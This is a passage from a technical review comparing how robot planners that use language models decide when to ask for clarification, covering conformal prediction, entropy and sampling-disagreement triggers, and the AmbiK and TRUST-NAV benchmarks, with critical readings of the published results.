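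If only 86 tasks needed a question, KnowNo asked at least 58 needless questions with GPT-4, Prompt Set at least 45 and the direct version of IntroPlan at least 51. IntroPlan's over-ask rate of 3.2% is low by the study's own labels, but a person who doesn't mind which cola arrives would get many more needless questions than they'd expect from that rate.

This objection does not affect the central result. The 63 clear tasks each have only one valid action, so covering one acceptable option is the same as listing all of them. KnowNo asked for help in 30 of these tasks and Prompt Set in 7.

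IntroPlan also gets more information from its labelled tasks than KnowNo does. KnowNo uses its 400 labelled tasks only to set a cutoff, while IntroPlan can look up the most similar tasks and the actions a person marked as valid in each. It can therefore learn the labelling conventions used in the test, such as treating the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl as settled. This may explain part of IntroPlan's lead over KnowNo, but it can't explain Prompt Set's lead, since Prompt Set is given only a few examples.

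With GPT-3.5, a knowledge base of about 100 examples was enough for the ordinary set, and going beyond 200 brought little or no improvement on either set. IntroPlan's longer prompts and written explanations roughly double the cost. On the ordinary set with GPT-4, KnowNo cost $4.80 and the direct version of IntroPlan cost $9.80.

### Why calibration lowered IntroPlan's scores

The direct version of IntroPlan did better than the conformal version on nearly every measure. On the safety set with GPT-4, the direct version succeeded in 96.5% of tasks, compared with 87.5% for the conformal version, and had exactly the right options in 93%, compared with 58%. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the conformal version gives a guarantee but is more conservative.

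The conformal version's sets included an option that departed from the instruction in 27.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the direct version. But the conformal version asked for help less often, in 63% of tasks compared with 67.5%, so "conservative" describes it only partly. On the ordinary set of tasks, the direct version asked 16 more questions, all about ambiguous tasks that the conformal version had missed.

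Much of the gap in success comes from the 85% target, because calibration raises the cutoff until the planner fails about as often as the target allows. The direct version has no target and happened to succeed in 96.5% of cases. A fair comparison would set the conformal version's target to 96.5% and count its questions. Liang and colleagues varied the target, but they compared the conformal version only with KnowNo and a calibrated Retrieval-Q-CoT. IntroPlan over-asked least of the three and had the highest exact set rate across the targets.

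The conformal planners' success rates were close to the rate the user requested. Across both models and both kitchen sets, KnowNo and the conformal version of IntroPlan succeeded 83% to 87.5% of the time, averaging 84.4%. That average is somewhat below the roughly 89% that the correction for an unlucky calibration set should produce, although Liang and colleagues report using the same δ of 0.01 as Ren and colleagues.

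The target doesn't explain the irrelevant options, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the assumption that options are mutually exclusive. The direct version can output "A, C" when both actions are valid. The conformal version allows only one letter, so two valid options have to split the probability, and the split may be very uneven. Suppose A and C are both valid and score 0.90 and 0.08, and an invalid option in another task also scores 0.08. Any cutoff low enough to keep C also includes the invalid option.

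Uneven sharing also lowers the cutoff. If the model always scores the top drawer higher when the person is equally likely to mean either drawer, the intended action scores low in half of these tasks. With the lower cutoff, the robot may then ask needless questions about clear instructions.

Liang and colleagues tried to remove the assumption by calibrating on whole combinations of options. They ask the model whether each combination contains all the valid options and no others, and score it by the probability of "yes". The planner keeps every combination that scores above a calibrated cutoff, and the guarantee is that the complete set of valid options is among them. The robot acts without asking only if one combination remains and it contains just one option.

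With GPT-4 on the ordinary set, IntroPlan over-asked less than two baselines calibrated the same way, at targets from 70% to 95%, and it overstepped less at every target. But the prediction sets were very conservative, and Liang and colleagues judged the method worse than the single-letter version. The strict rule for acting may be one reason. If the model has high confidence that Coke is valid but less confidence in Pepsi, both "Coke" and "Coke and Pepsi" can pass the cutoff, so the robot has to ask even if Coke is the only correct answer.

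## Paired ambiguous and unambiguous kitchen instructions: the AmbiK benchmark

In the kitchen tests so far, the clear and ambiguous instructions were separate tasks, so a planner might have asked more often about the ambiguous ones because of the ambiguity or because the objects and wording were different. Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK to separate these causes. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. The two instructions in a pair have the same kitchen and goal, but the ambiguous one leaves open one detail that the other specifies.

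### A jar of honey and two containers

In one pair, the kitchen has a plastic food storage container, a glass one, five kinds of pie, muesli, cornflakes and honey, along with the fridge, oven and other fixtures found in every AmbiK kitchen.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Clear instruction | "Fill the glass food storage container with honey for convenient storage." |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Fill the food storage container with honey." |
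| Type of ambiguity | Preference |
| Objects the person could mean | The plastic container or the glass one |
| Question that would settle it | "Which type of food storage container should I use to fill with honey?" |
| Answer | The glass one |
| Plan | Find the container and the honey, open the honey, fill the container, close the honey |
| Where the ambiguity starts | At the first step |
| Key word used in scoring | "glass" |

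The prompt contains the instruction, the steps already taken and the next step, so the planner only has to turn that next step into a specific action rather than write the plan. In the clear version, the next step mentions the glass container and the planner can almost copy it, while in the ambiguous version it has to guess or ask.

The scenes contain 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in the KnowNo dataset. The plans average about seven steps.

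### Which instructions deserve a question

The right choice depends on the user's preference in 42% of the 1,000 pairs, on common sense in 42.5% and on safety in 15.5%. For example, if the kitchen has chicken eggs and goose eggs, "Crack two eggs into the blender" is a common-sense case because most people would mean chicken eggs. The robot should ask only about preferences, so a perfect planner would ask in 420 of the 2,000 tasks, or 21%.

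Mistral wrote the clear instructions, and ChatGPT rewrote each one in three ways, one for each type of ambiguity. Human annotators then chose one of the three versions and corrected it. Under their guidelines, they had to choose the safety version if it sounded adequate, even if they preferred another, because safety cases were the hardest to collect. The annotators agreed with each other more than 95% of the time.

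Derner reused the preference pairs in November 2026 but kept only 171 of the 420. He required that the possible objects be in view and lead to different robot actions. He also left out 55 pairs in which the choice was between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would pick one without asking. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the review of the pairs, and many of the rejected ones were borderline rather than plainly wrong. Still, AmbiK evidently labels many cases as needing a question where another careful reader would not.

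People also ask for clarification less often than AmbiK requires. According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people seldom ask a clarifying question when language is ambiguous, and most of the ambiguity seems to be a deliberate way of keeping conversation short. A planner that skips a preference question on AmbiK may therefore be behaving much as a person would, but this does not justify asking about the unambiguous instruction in a pair.

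### Conformal prediction from repeated answers

Ivanova and colleagues tested three conformal methods (KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP) and two others (Binary and No Help) with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They calibrated the conformal methods on 100 examples, half of them unambiguous, with a target success level of 80%, and tested on 800 others.

*API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced LofreeCP, which is designed for models that don't reveal their token probabilities. LofreeCP asks the model the same question many times and treats frequent answers as ones the model is confident in. Su and colleagues suggest about 30 samples, because conformal prediction only needs the answers ranked in roughly the right order. Estimating a probability this way to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples.

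With so few samples, many answers tie, which makes the cutoff crude. LofreeCP breaks the ties with two further measures:

nonconformity score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S.

F is the share of samples that match the answer. H is the entropy of all the samples for that question, scaled so that it is 0 when they are all the same and 1 when they all differ. S is how close the answer is in meaning to the most common one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much H and S count.

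Suppose seven of ten sampled answers are the glass container and three are the plastic one, so H is about 0.27. With both weights at 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8, the plastic container scores −0.3 + 0.027 − 0.08, or about −0.35. The glass container scores about −0.67, since the most common answer gets no similarity term. If calibration sets the cutoff at −0.3, both scores fall below it, so both containers stay in the prediction set and the robot asks for help.

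In Su and colleagues' question-answering tests, LofreeCP mostly gave smaller sets than conformal methods that use token probabilities. On trivia questions with a 75% target, its sets averaged 1.43 answers, compared with 1.55 for the best of those methods. Su and colleagues tuned LofreeCP's two weights on separate validation data, whereas Ivanova and colleagues fixed both at 0.1.

### The same help rate for both halves of a pair

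The table gives the main results in percent. The robot should never ask for help on "clear" tasks and always ask on "preference" tasks. Intent coverage is the share of key words, such as "glass", that appear in the prediction set. A planner tells a pair apart if its prediction set is larger for the ambiguous version or, for Binary, if it labels only that version "Uncertain".

| Method | Model | Help, clear | Help, preference | Intent coverage, clear | Intent coverage, preference | Pairs told apart |
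|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 6 | 27 |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| KnowNo | Llama-2-7B | 58 | 56 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| KnowNo | Llama-3-8B | 52 | 50 | 36 | 17 | 40 |
| LAP | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| LAP | GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| LAP | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LAP | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8 | 29 | 13 | 40 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 28 |
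| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-2-7B | 100 | 99 | 53 | 47 | 3 |
| LofreeCP | Llama-3-8B | 75 | 77 | 44 | 29 | 44 |
| Binary | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 34 | 4 |
| Binary | GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 33 | 3 |
| Binary | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 87 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary | Llama-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 58 | 62 | 0 |

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the planners typically either always ask for help or never do. That fits many of the results, but some planners asked in about a fifth or half of the tasks. The more consistent failure is that each planner asked about as often in clear tasks as in preference tasks. With both GPT models, LofreeCP asked more often in the clear ones.

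If the test examples have the same mix of tasks as the whole benchmark, LofreeCP with GPT-4 asked for help in 22% of all tasks, close to the ideal 21%. But it asked in only 18% of the preference tasks, where a robot that asked at random 22% of the time would have correctly asked slightly more often.

The correct help rate, which is the share of tasks in which the robot correctly decides whether to ask, has a similar weakness. Because only 21% of tasks call for a question, a robot that never asks is right 79% of the time. LofreeCP with GPT-4 was right about 65% of the time.

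#### Pairs told apart

Ivanova and colleagues write in their text that only LofreeCP told more than 10% of pairs apart, but their table gives KnowNo 16% to 40% with the four models above and LAP up to 40%.

The table also conflicts with their help rates. By their definition, a pair counts only if the ambiguous version has the larger set and the clear version's set isn't empty. The ambiguous version's set must then hold at least two options, so the robot asks for help. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo is reported to have told 27% of pairs apart and never asked for help, which can't both be true. Perhaps the calculation included pairs in which the clear version had an empty set and the ambiguous one had a single option, which wouldn't show that KnowNo detected ambiguity.

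KnowNo's 40% with Llama-3-8B is at least possible, since the robot asked in about half the tasks, but chance alone would produce much of it. If half the sets hold one option, the rest are split evenly among two, three and four options, and the two sets in a pair are unrelated, the ambiguous version would have the larger set a third of the time.

#### Binary's better coverage

Binary covered the intent better than the three conformal methods on every type of task with both GPT models and Llama-3-8B, but only on clear tasks with Llama-2-7B. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that Binary may be the more effective method.

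This result probably doesn't concern asking for help. Binary names one action, and the coverage score checks whether that action contains the key words. No Help gets its single action from the same prompt, so it should have the same coverage, but Ivanova and colleagues report 0% for it with every model. Either those zeros are an artefact or Binary got some credit for its "Uncertain" labels. Either way, the zeros don't support the paper's conclusion that the model's top choice is insufficient.

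Binary's help rates of 0% are misleading too. They seem to include only sets with more than one option, which Binary never produces. With Llama-2-7B, Binary distinguished the ambiguous task from the unambiguous one in 17% of pairs, so it must have labelled at least 17% of the ambiguous tasks "Uncertain". With the GPT models, it did so in only 3% or 4% of pairs, so despite its good coverage, it could almost never distinguish tasks that needed a question from those that didn't.

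### How coverage fell so far below 80%

The highest intent coverage of any conformal method was 53%, although all of them had a target of 80%. There are several possible reasons.

Intent coverage measures whether expected words appear, not whether actions are correct. The annotators allowed for synonyms, such as "fridge" and "refrigerator", but a suitable action can still lack the expected word, and a bad one can contain it. Calibration was also looser than the test. For the honey task, calibration accepted either container, while the test counted only "glass". If calibration used whichever container the model scored higher, as KnowNo does when several answers are acceptable, a prediction set with only the plastic container would satisfy the guarantee and still score zero. This could explain some of the low coverage in preference tasks, but not the 28% coverage in clear tasks for KnowNo with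 GPT-3.5.

The AmbiK prompts leave out KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", so if the model's four suggestions are all wrong, no cutoff can put the right action in the set. LofreeCP has the same problem when the intended action never appears among its samples. With Llama-2-7B, LofreeCP asked for help in almost every task, but its sets contained only about half the key words. A lower cutoff could hardly have made it ask more often, and the missing words were probably never among the options.

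With 100 calibration examples and an 80% coverage target, about one calibration set in a hundred will give true coverage below 70%. An unlucky set could therefore put coverage ten percentage points below the target, but not fifty.

Ivanova and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to GPT models scoring their top option much higher than the others. This would explain the result for a cutoff chosen by hand, but calibration should have made the robot ask more, as it did with Wang and colleagues' small Gemma model.

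#### A clue in the published cutoffs

The calibration values that Ivanova and colleagues publish suggest another explanation for KnowNo's results. KnowNo's value for Llama-3-8B is 0.17. If this were q̂, the nonconformity cutoff, an option would need a confidence of at least 0.83 to stay in the set. Two options can't both reach that level, so the robot would never ask for help. But it asked in about half the tasks, so 0.17 was probably the minimum confidence an option needed.

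The value is 1.00 for both GPT models. Used as a minimum confidence, it removes every option except those with a confidence of almost 1.00. The robot then never asks for help, and many of its sets are empty, which fits the 0% help rate and the low coverage.

A correct calibration would choose such a strict cutoff only if the intended action nearly always got full confidence, in which case coverage would be high. The pattern could come from mistakenly taking the 81st smallest *confidence* score from the 100 calibration examples instead of the 81st smallest *nonconformity* score. The intended action would then pass about 20% of the time instead of 80%. KnowNo's intent coverage, averaged over all the task types, was about 20% with GPT-3.5, though it ranged from 7% to 32% with the other models in the table. The published values don't establish what happened, but they make the 0% help rates poor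 evidence about how a properly calibrated planner behaves.

The LAP results are also hard to trust. Ivanova and colleagues describe LAP as multiplying the logarithm of each option's probability by its feasibility score, whereas Mullen and Manocha multiply the confidence itself. The logarithm of a probability is negative, and it is zero when the model is certain. An impossible action, with a feasibility score of zero, would therefore look certain. The code may differ from this description, but other details also raise doubts. The only worked example in the feasibility prompt has the answer "True", so the prompt contains no example of an infeasible action. LAP's intent coverage on clear tasks with GPT-3.5 is 2% in one appendix table and 41% in another.

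### KnowNo on its own kitchen tasks

Ivanova and colleagues also ran their versions of the methods on the 300 tasks from Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials, using GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Method | Help rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 80% or 85% | 79% |
| LAP | 31% | 17% |
| LofreeCP | 27% | 14% |
| Binary | 99% | Not reported |

The main text gives KnowNo's help rate as 80%, but the appendix gives 85%. At 85%, KnowNo would have asked about at least 65% of the clear instructions, rather than the 54% calculated earlier.

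Ren and colleagues reported 87% success with an older GPT-3.5, and Ivanova and colleagues attribute their own lower result to the change of model. A simpler explanation is that Ivanova and colleagues aimed for 80% success and Ren and colleagues for 85%. On these tasks, KnowNo's success rate was within one percentage point of the target.

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that KnowNo's good results depend on simple, uniform tasks and that AmbiK is harder. AmbiK probably is harder, since its kitchens are crowded and its instructions closely matched, but a conformal planner should ask for help more often on harder tasks. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo's help rate instead fell from at least 80% on its own tasks to zero on AmbiK. Difficulty also can't be the main reason for the poor coverage of LAP and LofreeCP, which had very low success rates even on the simpler tasks.

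In one experiment on task difficulty, Ivanova and colleagues removed the earlier steps of the plan from the prompt, which turned each AmbiK task into a single action. KnowNo's intent coverage fell from 36% to 29% on clear tasks and from 6% to 2% on preference tasks. These figures also come from GPT-3.5 but differ somewhat from those in the main results. The multi-step format therefore does not explain KnowNo's low coverage. No test varied the number of objects in the kitchen.

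### Newer models on household instructions

Derner tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. All three are much newer than the models in the AmbiK study. His household test has 441 instructions, of which 87 are ambiguous ones from AmbiK and 183 are clear. The robot should refuse the rest because they are impossible or unsafe.

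Besides CATWAY, the direct prompt and the prompt that states the costs, he tested a conformal rule whose set contains labels for the instruction instead of possible actions, as in KnowNo. The model classifies the instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and a calibrated cutoff determines which labels stay in the set. The robot acts if only "clear" remains, refuses if only labels that call for refusal remain, and otherwise asks. Both prompts have the model choose whether to act, ask or refuse.

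Derner ran the same methods on TRUST-NAV, a benchmark of navigation instructions for a smart home. It has no unsafe instructions, and 39 of the 198 he used are ambiguous. The table shows averages over the three models with and without reasoning. A lower cost is better.

| Method | Household: asks | Household: acts on clear instructions | Household: cost | TRUST-NAV: asks | TRUST-NAV: acts on clear instructions | TRUST-NAV: cost |
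|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal rule | 19% | 86% | 0.40 | 29% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Direct prompt | 23% | 92% | 0.83 | 56% | 88% | 0.40 |
| Prompt with costs | 18% | 91% | 0.57 | 34% | 86% | 0.19 |
| CATWAY | 29% | 72% | 0.28 | 31% | 77% | 0.12 |

On the household test, the conformal rule asked slightly less often than the direct prompt and had about half its cost. Its advantage came from the unclear instructions, since it failed to act on 14% of the clear ones, compared with 8% for the direct prompt. CATWAY showed the same pattern more strongly and hesitated most over clear instructions.

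With the direct prompt, the robot asked for help on 56% of TRUST-NAV instructions, although only 20% are ambiguous. It acted on 88% of the clear instructions, so it asked about at most 12% of them. Even if it asked about every ambiguous instruction, it must also have asked about roughly 90% of the infeasible ones. Derner counts these questions as errors because the robot should have refused. If the test had not allowed refusal, asking might have been the right response, so the permitted responses can change a help rate a great deal.

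The comparison isn't quite even. Derner calibrated the conformal rule on 432 labelled household instructions and gave it ten samples for each decision, whereas the prompting methods used no labels and one response per decision. He also didn't compare the methods at equal success rates, and the household rates combine AmbiK with other sources.

Research on ambiguous text outside robotics gives mixed evidence on whether prompting alone is enough. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) tested three open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on ambiguous questions. When prompted directly, the models rated an ambiguous question as more ambiguous than a clear one 49% to 58% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models recognised ambiguous questions but rarely asked for clarification.

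Reasoning can help models detect ambiguity, but it sometimes makes them worse at clear cases. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to only one person or to either of two. With one prompt, o3 detected 73% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 42% of the clear ones correctly. With another, the figures were 84% and 36%.

In Derner's household test, a short reasoning step made the models' confidence more reliable. Without it, when a model labeled an instruction clear in all ten samples, the label was wrong 11% to 19% of the time, depending on the model. With reasoning, the error rate fell to between 4% and 6%.

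## Entropy and sampling-disagreement cutoffs

Derner's planners judged how certain a model was by sampling its answer ten times and checking how much the samples agreed. Some planners ask the person for help whenever repeated answers differ by more than a cutoff. Others use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its confidence over the options. A planner with access to the model's scores can calculate entropy from a single query.

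### How an entropy rule decides

For candidate actions with confidence scores p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

measured in nats. It is 0 when one option has all the confidence, and about 1.61 when five options share it equally. The robot asks for help if H is above the cutoff.

The table compares this rule with KnowNo's for three sets of scores, using the cutoff of 0.21 from the earlier example. The last column gives the chance that the top option is wrong, assuming the scores are true probabilities.

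| Scores | Entropy | KnowNo | Top option wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.41, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.18 | Asks | 56% |
| 0.62, 0.14, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 | 1.18 | Acts | 38% |
| 0.78, 0.22, 0, 0, 0 | 0.53 | Asks | 22% |

The first two rows have nearly the same entropy, so an entropy rule treats them alike. KnowNo asks for help when there are two strong candidates and acts when there is one strong candidate and several weak ones. With an entropy cutoff of 1, the two rules make opposite choices in the second and third rows.

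KnowNo isn't clearly right in those rows. If the scores were true probabilities and every question led to success, the robot would make the fewest mistakes for a given number of questions by asking wherever its top score was lowest. It would ask in the second row before the third, as the entropy rule does. But the entropy rule can't put the first row ahead of the second, although the risk of a mistake is much higher in the first. Which rule works better therefore depends on the scores a model tends to produce. When only two actions are possible, suitable cutoffs make KnowNo and the entropy rule ask in the same tasks, as they do for KnowNo and Simple Set.

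Ivanova and colleagues describe earlier planners that ask for help when the gap between the top two scores is below a threshold set by the user. The gaps in the table are 0.03, 0.48 and 0.56. As the threshold rises, this rule would first ask for help in the riskiest row, where the gap is 0.03.

An entropy rule can trigger a request for help but, unlike KnowNo, it doesn't produce a shortlist, so the robot has to offer the person every option or ask an open question.

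### Calibrating an entropy cutoff

A planner can use entropy as its uncertainty score and calibration to choose the cutoff. *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (2024) used entropy cutoffs to filter out unreliable judgements by the vision-language model LLaVA about whether a robot had failed. It suggests using conformal prediction to set the cutoff in future work.

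*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) calibrates an entropy cutoff with conformal prediction. The aim is to miss at most 20% of the steps in which a robot needs help. With 99 steps labelled as needing help, for example, the robot would ask whenever the entropy reached the 20th smallest value among them.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrated against whole tasks. Their procedure runs the robot on N calibration tasks with each of K candidate cutoffs and counts the failures F. It accepts a cutoff if

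P(B ≤ F) ≤ δ/K, where B follows a binomial distribution with N trials and failure rate ε.

A robot whose true failure rate was the maximum allowed would very rarely do this well by luck. The procedure picks the accepted cutoff that led the robot to ask for the least help.

For example, with 200 calibration tasks, a 20% failure limit, ten candidate cutoffs and δ = 0.05, each cutoff has to pass at 0.5%. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would have a 0.36% chance of failing 25 times or fewer, and a 0.64% chance of failing 26 times or fewer. The procedure therefore accepts only cutoffs with at most 25 failures, a rate of 12.5%. This assurance makes the robot ask more questions, as does KnowNo's correction for an unlucky calibration set.

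### Disagreement between samples in CLARA

The planner in *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) measures disagreement between sampled plans. It queries the language model 15 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples and a different order of the objects in the scene. Each prompt also includes an instruction to consider that the goal may be ambiguous. The planner then converts the key words in the answers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and averages the distances between them.

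In Park and colleagues' example, a person tells the robot to pick a block, and three samples name the yellow, red and blue blocks. The distances between the three answers are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, which average about 2.2. If every sample named the yellow block, the average would be 0. With distances, "cup" and "mug" count as a smaller disagreement than "cup" and "sponge". But this could understate the disagreement between words such as "left" and "right", which often have similar vectors but call for different actions.

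If the disagreement is above the cutoff, CLARA prompts the model to check whether the robot could do the task. If the answer is yes, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and asks the person a question. Otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible.

CLARA's cutoff also comes from data. Park and colleagues collected commands known to be clear and set the cutoff at the 80th percentile of those commands' disagreement scores. About 20% of new clear commands from the same source should then exceed it, so at most that share should lead to an unnecessary question. Unlike KnowNo's calibration, this limits unnecessary questions but not mistakes, so CLARA can miss any number of ambiguous commands. For example, it missed "Cook something delicious for me", which scored 1.22 against a cutoff of 1.24, and the robot planned to heat some bacon and bread.

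#### Disagreement against entropy

Park and colleagues built a dataset called SaGC (Situational Awareness for Goal Classification). It has about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots, of which 1,749 are clear, 1,560 ambiguous and 1,917 infeasible. The same command can be in different classes depending on the robot. For example, "He looks tired, can you help him?" is clear for a cooking robot that can make coffee but infeasible for a cleaning robot. GPT-3.5 generated most of the commands from handwritten examples, and four people checked them.

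The table shows how well each uncertainty score separated clear commands from the rest, measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unclear command scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The entropies are for the generated text, not a list of candidate actions, and the entropy in the last column is divided by the text's length.

| Test | Model | Disagreement | Entropy | Entropy by length |
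|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaGC | LLaMA | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.736 |
| SaGC | InstructGPT | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Simulated tabletop | LLaMA | 0.602 | 0.725 | 0.642 |
| Simulated tabletop | InstructGPT | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.839 |
| Real robot, 18 commands | InstructGPT | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.972 |

Disagreement was slightly better than entropy with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, but clearly worse with LLaMA on the tabletop. Like LofreeCP, it works without access to the model's probabilities, but it needs many queries per decision.

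Park and colleagues don't convert these scores into help rates, but a rough estimate is possible. If the scores of clear and unclear commands followed bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that flagged 20% of clear commands would catch about 77% of unclear ones at an AUROC of 0.870, and about 32% at 0.602.

InstructGPT's tabletop score fell from 0.864 to 0.762 when the worked examples stayed the same across samples. Like Ensemble Set, CLARA can fail when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the agreement looks like certainty.

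#### Disagreement against prompting

Park and colleagues also compared CLARA with two prompting methods. Inner Monologue puts examples of when to ask in the prompt, while a modified version of CLAM has the model classify the command directly. They compared the methods by F1, which is high only if most questions concern ambiguous commands and most ambiguous commands lead to a question.

| Model, simulated tabletop | CLARA | Inner Monologue | Modified CLAM |
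|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Each method came first with one of the three models. With GPT-3.5, asking a question raised success on ambiguous commands by 49 percentage points under Inner Monologue and 24 under CLARA. With InstructGPT, the gains were 26 and 39 points. These results don't establish that sampling is better than prompting. Park and colleagues didn't include a conformal planner.

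### Entropy and KnowNo on the same tasks

Very few studies compare entropy and conformal triggers directly. The clearest comparison is by Lidard and colleagues, who ran KnowNo and a rule called Entropy Set on the same four tasks. Entropy Set keeps only the top action when entropy is low, but keeps every action and has the robot ask for help when entropy is high.

One task was the simulated hallway described earlier. In another, a simulated robot had to predict which household object a person would fetch and stay out of the way. The other two tasks used real arms and GPT-4 with vision. In the sorting task, an arm had to infer a person's sorting rule and put objects into three bins. The rule could be unclear for a carrot, for example, when one bin held vegetables and another held orange things. In the two-arm task, the robot had to choose among five bins after a vague instruction such as "put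 it in the bin".

| Task | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help | Entropy Set: success | Entropy Set: help | No Help: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 87% | 58% | 61% | 3% | 59% |
| Household navigation | 88% | 58% | 79% | 38% | 61% |
| Sorting | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Two arms | 75% | 93% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

Lidard and colleagues matched coverage between KnowNo, Simple Set and their own planner, but not Entropy Set, and they list no target level for its cutoff. Entropy Set's help rate ranged from 3% to 100%, so its results in the hallway and sorting tasks reflect where the cutoff was set more than how well entropy works as a score.

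Household navigation gives a slightly better comparison. KnowNo asked for help in 58% of tasks and raised the success rate by 27 percentage points over a robot that never asked. Entropy Set asked in 38% and raised it by 18 points. Both asked in about 2.1 tasks for each extra success. A planner's first questions are usually the most useful, so if the two methods were equally good, Entropy Set should have had a lower ratio because it asked less often.

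In the two-arm task, Entropy Set asked less often than KnowNo and succeeded 19 points more often, but most of that lead probably comes from the scoring. KnowNo asked in 93% of tasks and failed in 25%, so in at least 18% of tasks it must have asked and still failed because the right action wasn't on its shortlist. Entropy Set can't fail this way because it lists every action. In Lidard and colleagues' description of the robot, the person answers a question by stating what they want, and the robot does it. Under that rule, KnowNo would have succeeded in at least 93% of tasks.

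There is also little sign that entropy identified the tasks where the robot needed help. The robot was right 40% of the time without help. If it had asked at random in 88% of tasks and always succeeded after asking, its success rate would have been 40% + 0.88 × 60%, or about 93%, close to the 94% that Entropy Set reached.

Lidard and colleagues also varied the settings and plotted success against help, which is a fairer test than one cutoff per method. Their planner consistently needed less help than the others to reach the same success rate. In the hallway task, they found that entropy and Simple Set often asked for too much help and did worse as the desired success rate rose.

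### Robots that choose movements directly

The closest comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve robots that produce movements directly, often using a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The uncertainty is usually about whether the next movement will work, and less often about what the person meant. Help typically means that someone takes over the controls, so their help rates aren't comparable with KnowNo's.

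#### Entropy as the conformal score

Karli and colleagues tested their calibrated entropy cutoff on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot. They labelled a step as needing help if the robot's next action would not contribute to the task. They compared the cutoff with a small classifier, trained on labelled steps, that took as input the entropy of each piece of the motor command in sequence, along with three other measures of uncertainty.

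| Trigger | Steps needing help that it caught | Triggers that were warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated entropy cutoff | 82% | 32% |
| Trained classifier | 78% | 80% |

The calibrated entropy cutoff caught slightly more than the intended 80% of steps that needed help, but only about a third of its requests were necessary. That is barely better than asking at random. The published accuracy figures imply that roughly 27% of steps needed help, so about 27% of random requests would have been necessary. Among steps that needed no help, the entropy cutoff triggered a request in about 64% and the classifier in about 7%.

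In a separate analysis of timing, an entropy cutoff calibrated on the outcomes of whole runs fired in only 3% of steps in successful runs and 12% in failed ones, while the classifier fired in 5% and 47%. The entropy cutoff's low rates are hard to reconcile with the first test, in which a cutoff calibrated the same way must have fired in well over half of all steps. In both analyses, though, the classifier was better at telling good steps or runs from bad ones.

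#### Entropy against a learned score

Liu and colleagues calibrated entropy and two other scores with the same procedure and target success rates. Their simulated robot looks up expert demonstrations that resemble the current scene and uses them to choose its next movement. The other two scores were the difference between the current image and those in the demonstrations, and a learned estimate of how far the robot's movement would be from an expert's. When the robot asked for help, a separately trained control program supplied the movement rather than a person.

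| Trigger | Task success | Decisions with help |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 62.8% | 0% |
| Random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Image difference, calibrated | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Entropy, calibrated | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Learned estimate, calibrated | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The figures here are averages over four groups of tasks. With the learned estimate, the share of decisions needing help was 10 percentage points lower than with entropy, and the success rate was slightly higher. Both methods used calibrated cutoffs, so the difference comes from the scores. Entropy still raised the success rate by 7.4 points over never asking, while random requests raised it by only 2.7 points with somewhat less help.

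This is the best evidence that entropy has problems beyond an uncalibrated cutoff. There is some doubt about the calibration, however, because a strict acceptance test should normally put success several points above the target. In the three groups with an 80% target, entropy's success rates were 80.2%, 77.8% and 81.5%. The learned estimate also missed the target once, at 78.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute that miss to the limited number of test runs.

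#### Disagreement against a conformal planner

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* compared its conformal planner with EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several trained control policies disagree about the next movement. The comparison used the share of steps in which a person intervened.

| Task | Conformal planner | Policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin, real robot | 6% | 16% |
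| Inserting a block, real robot | 5% | 26% |
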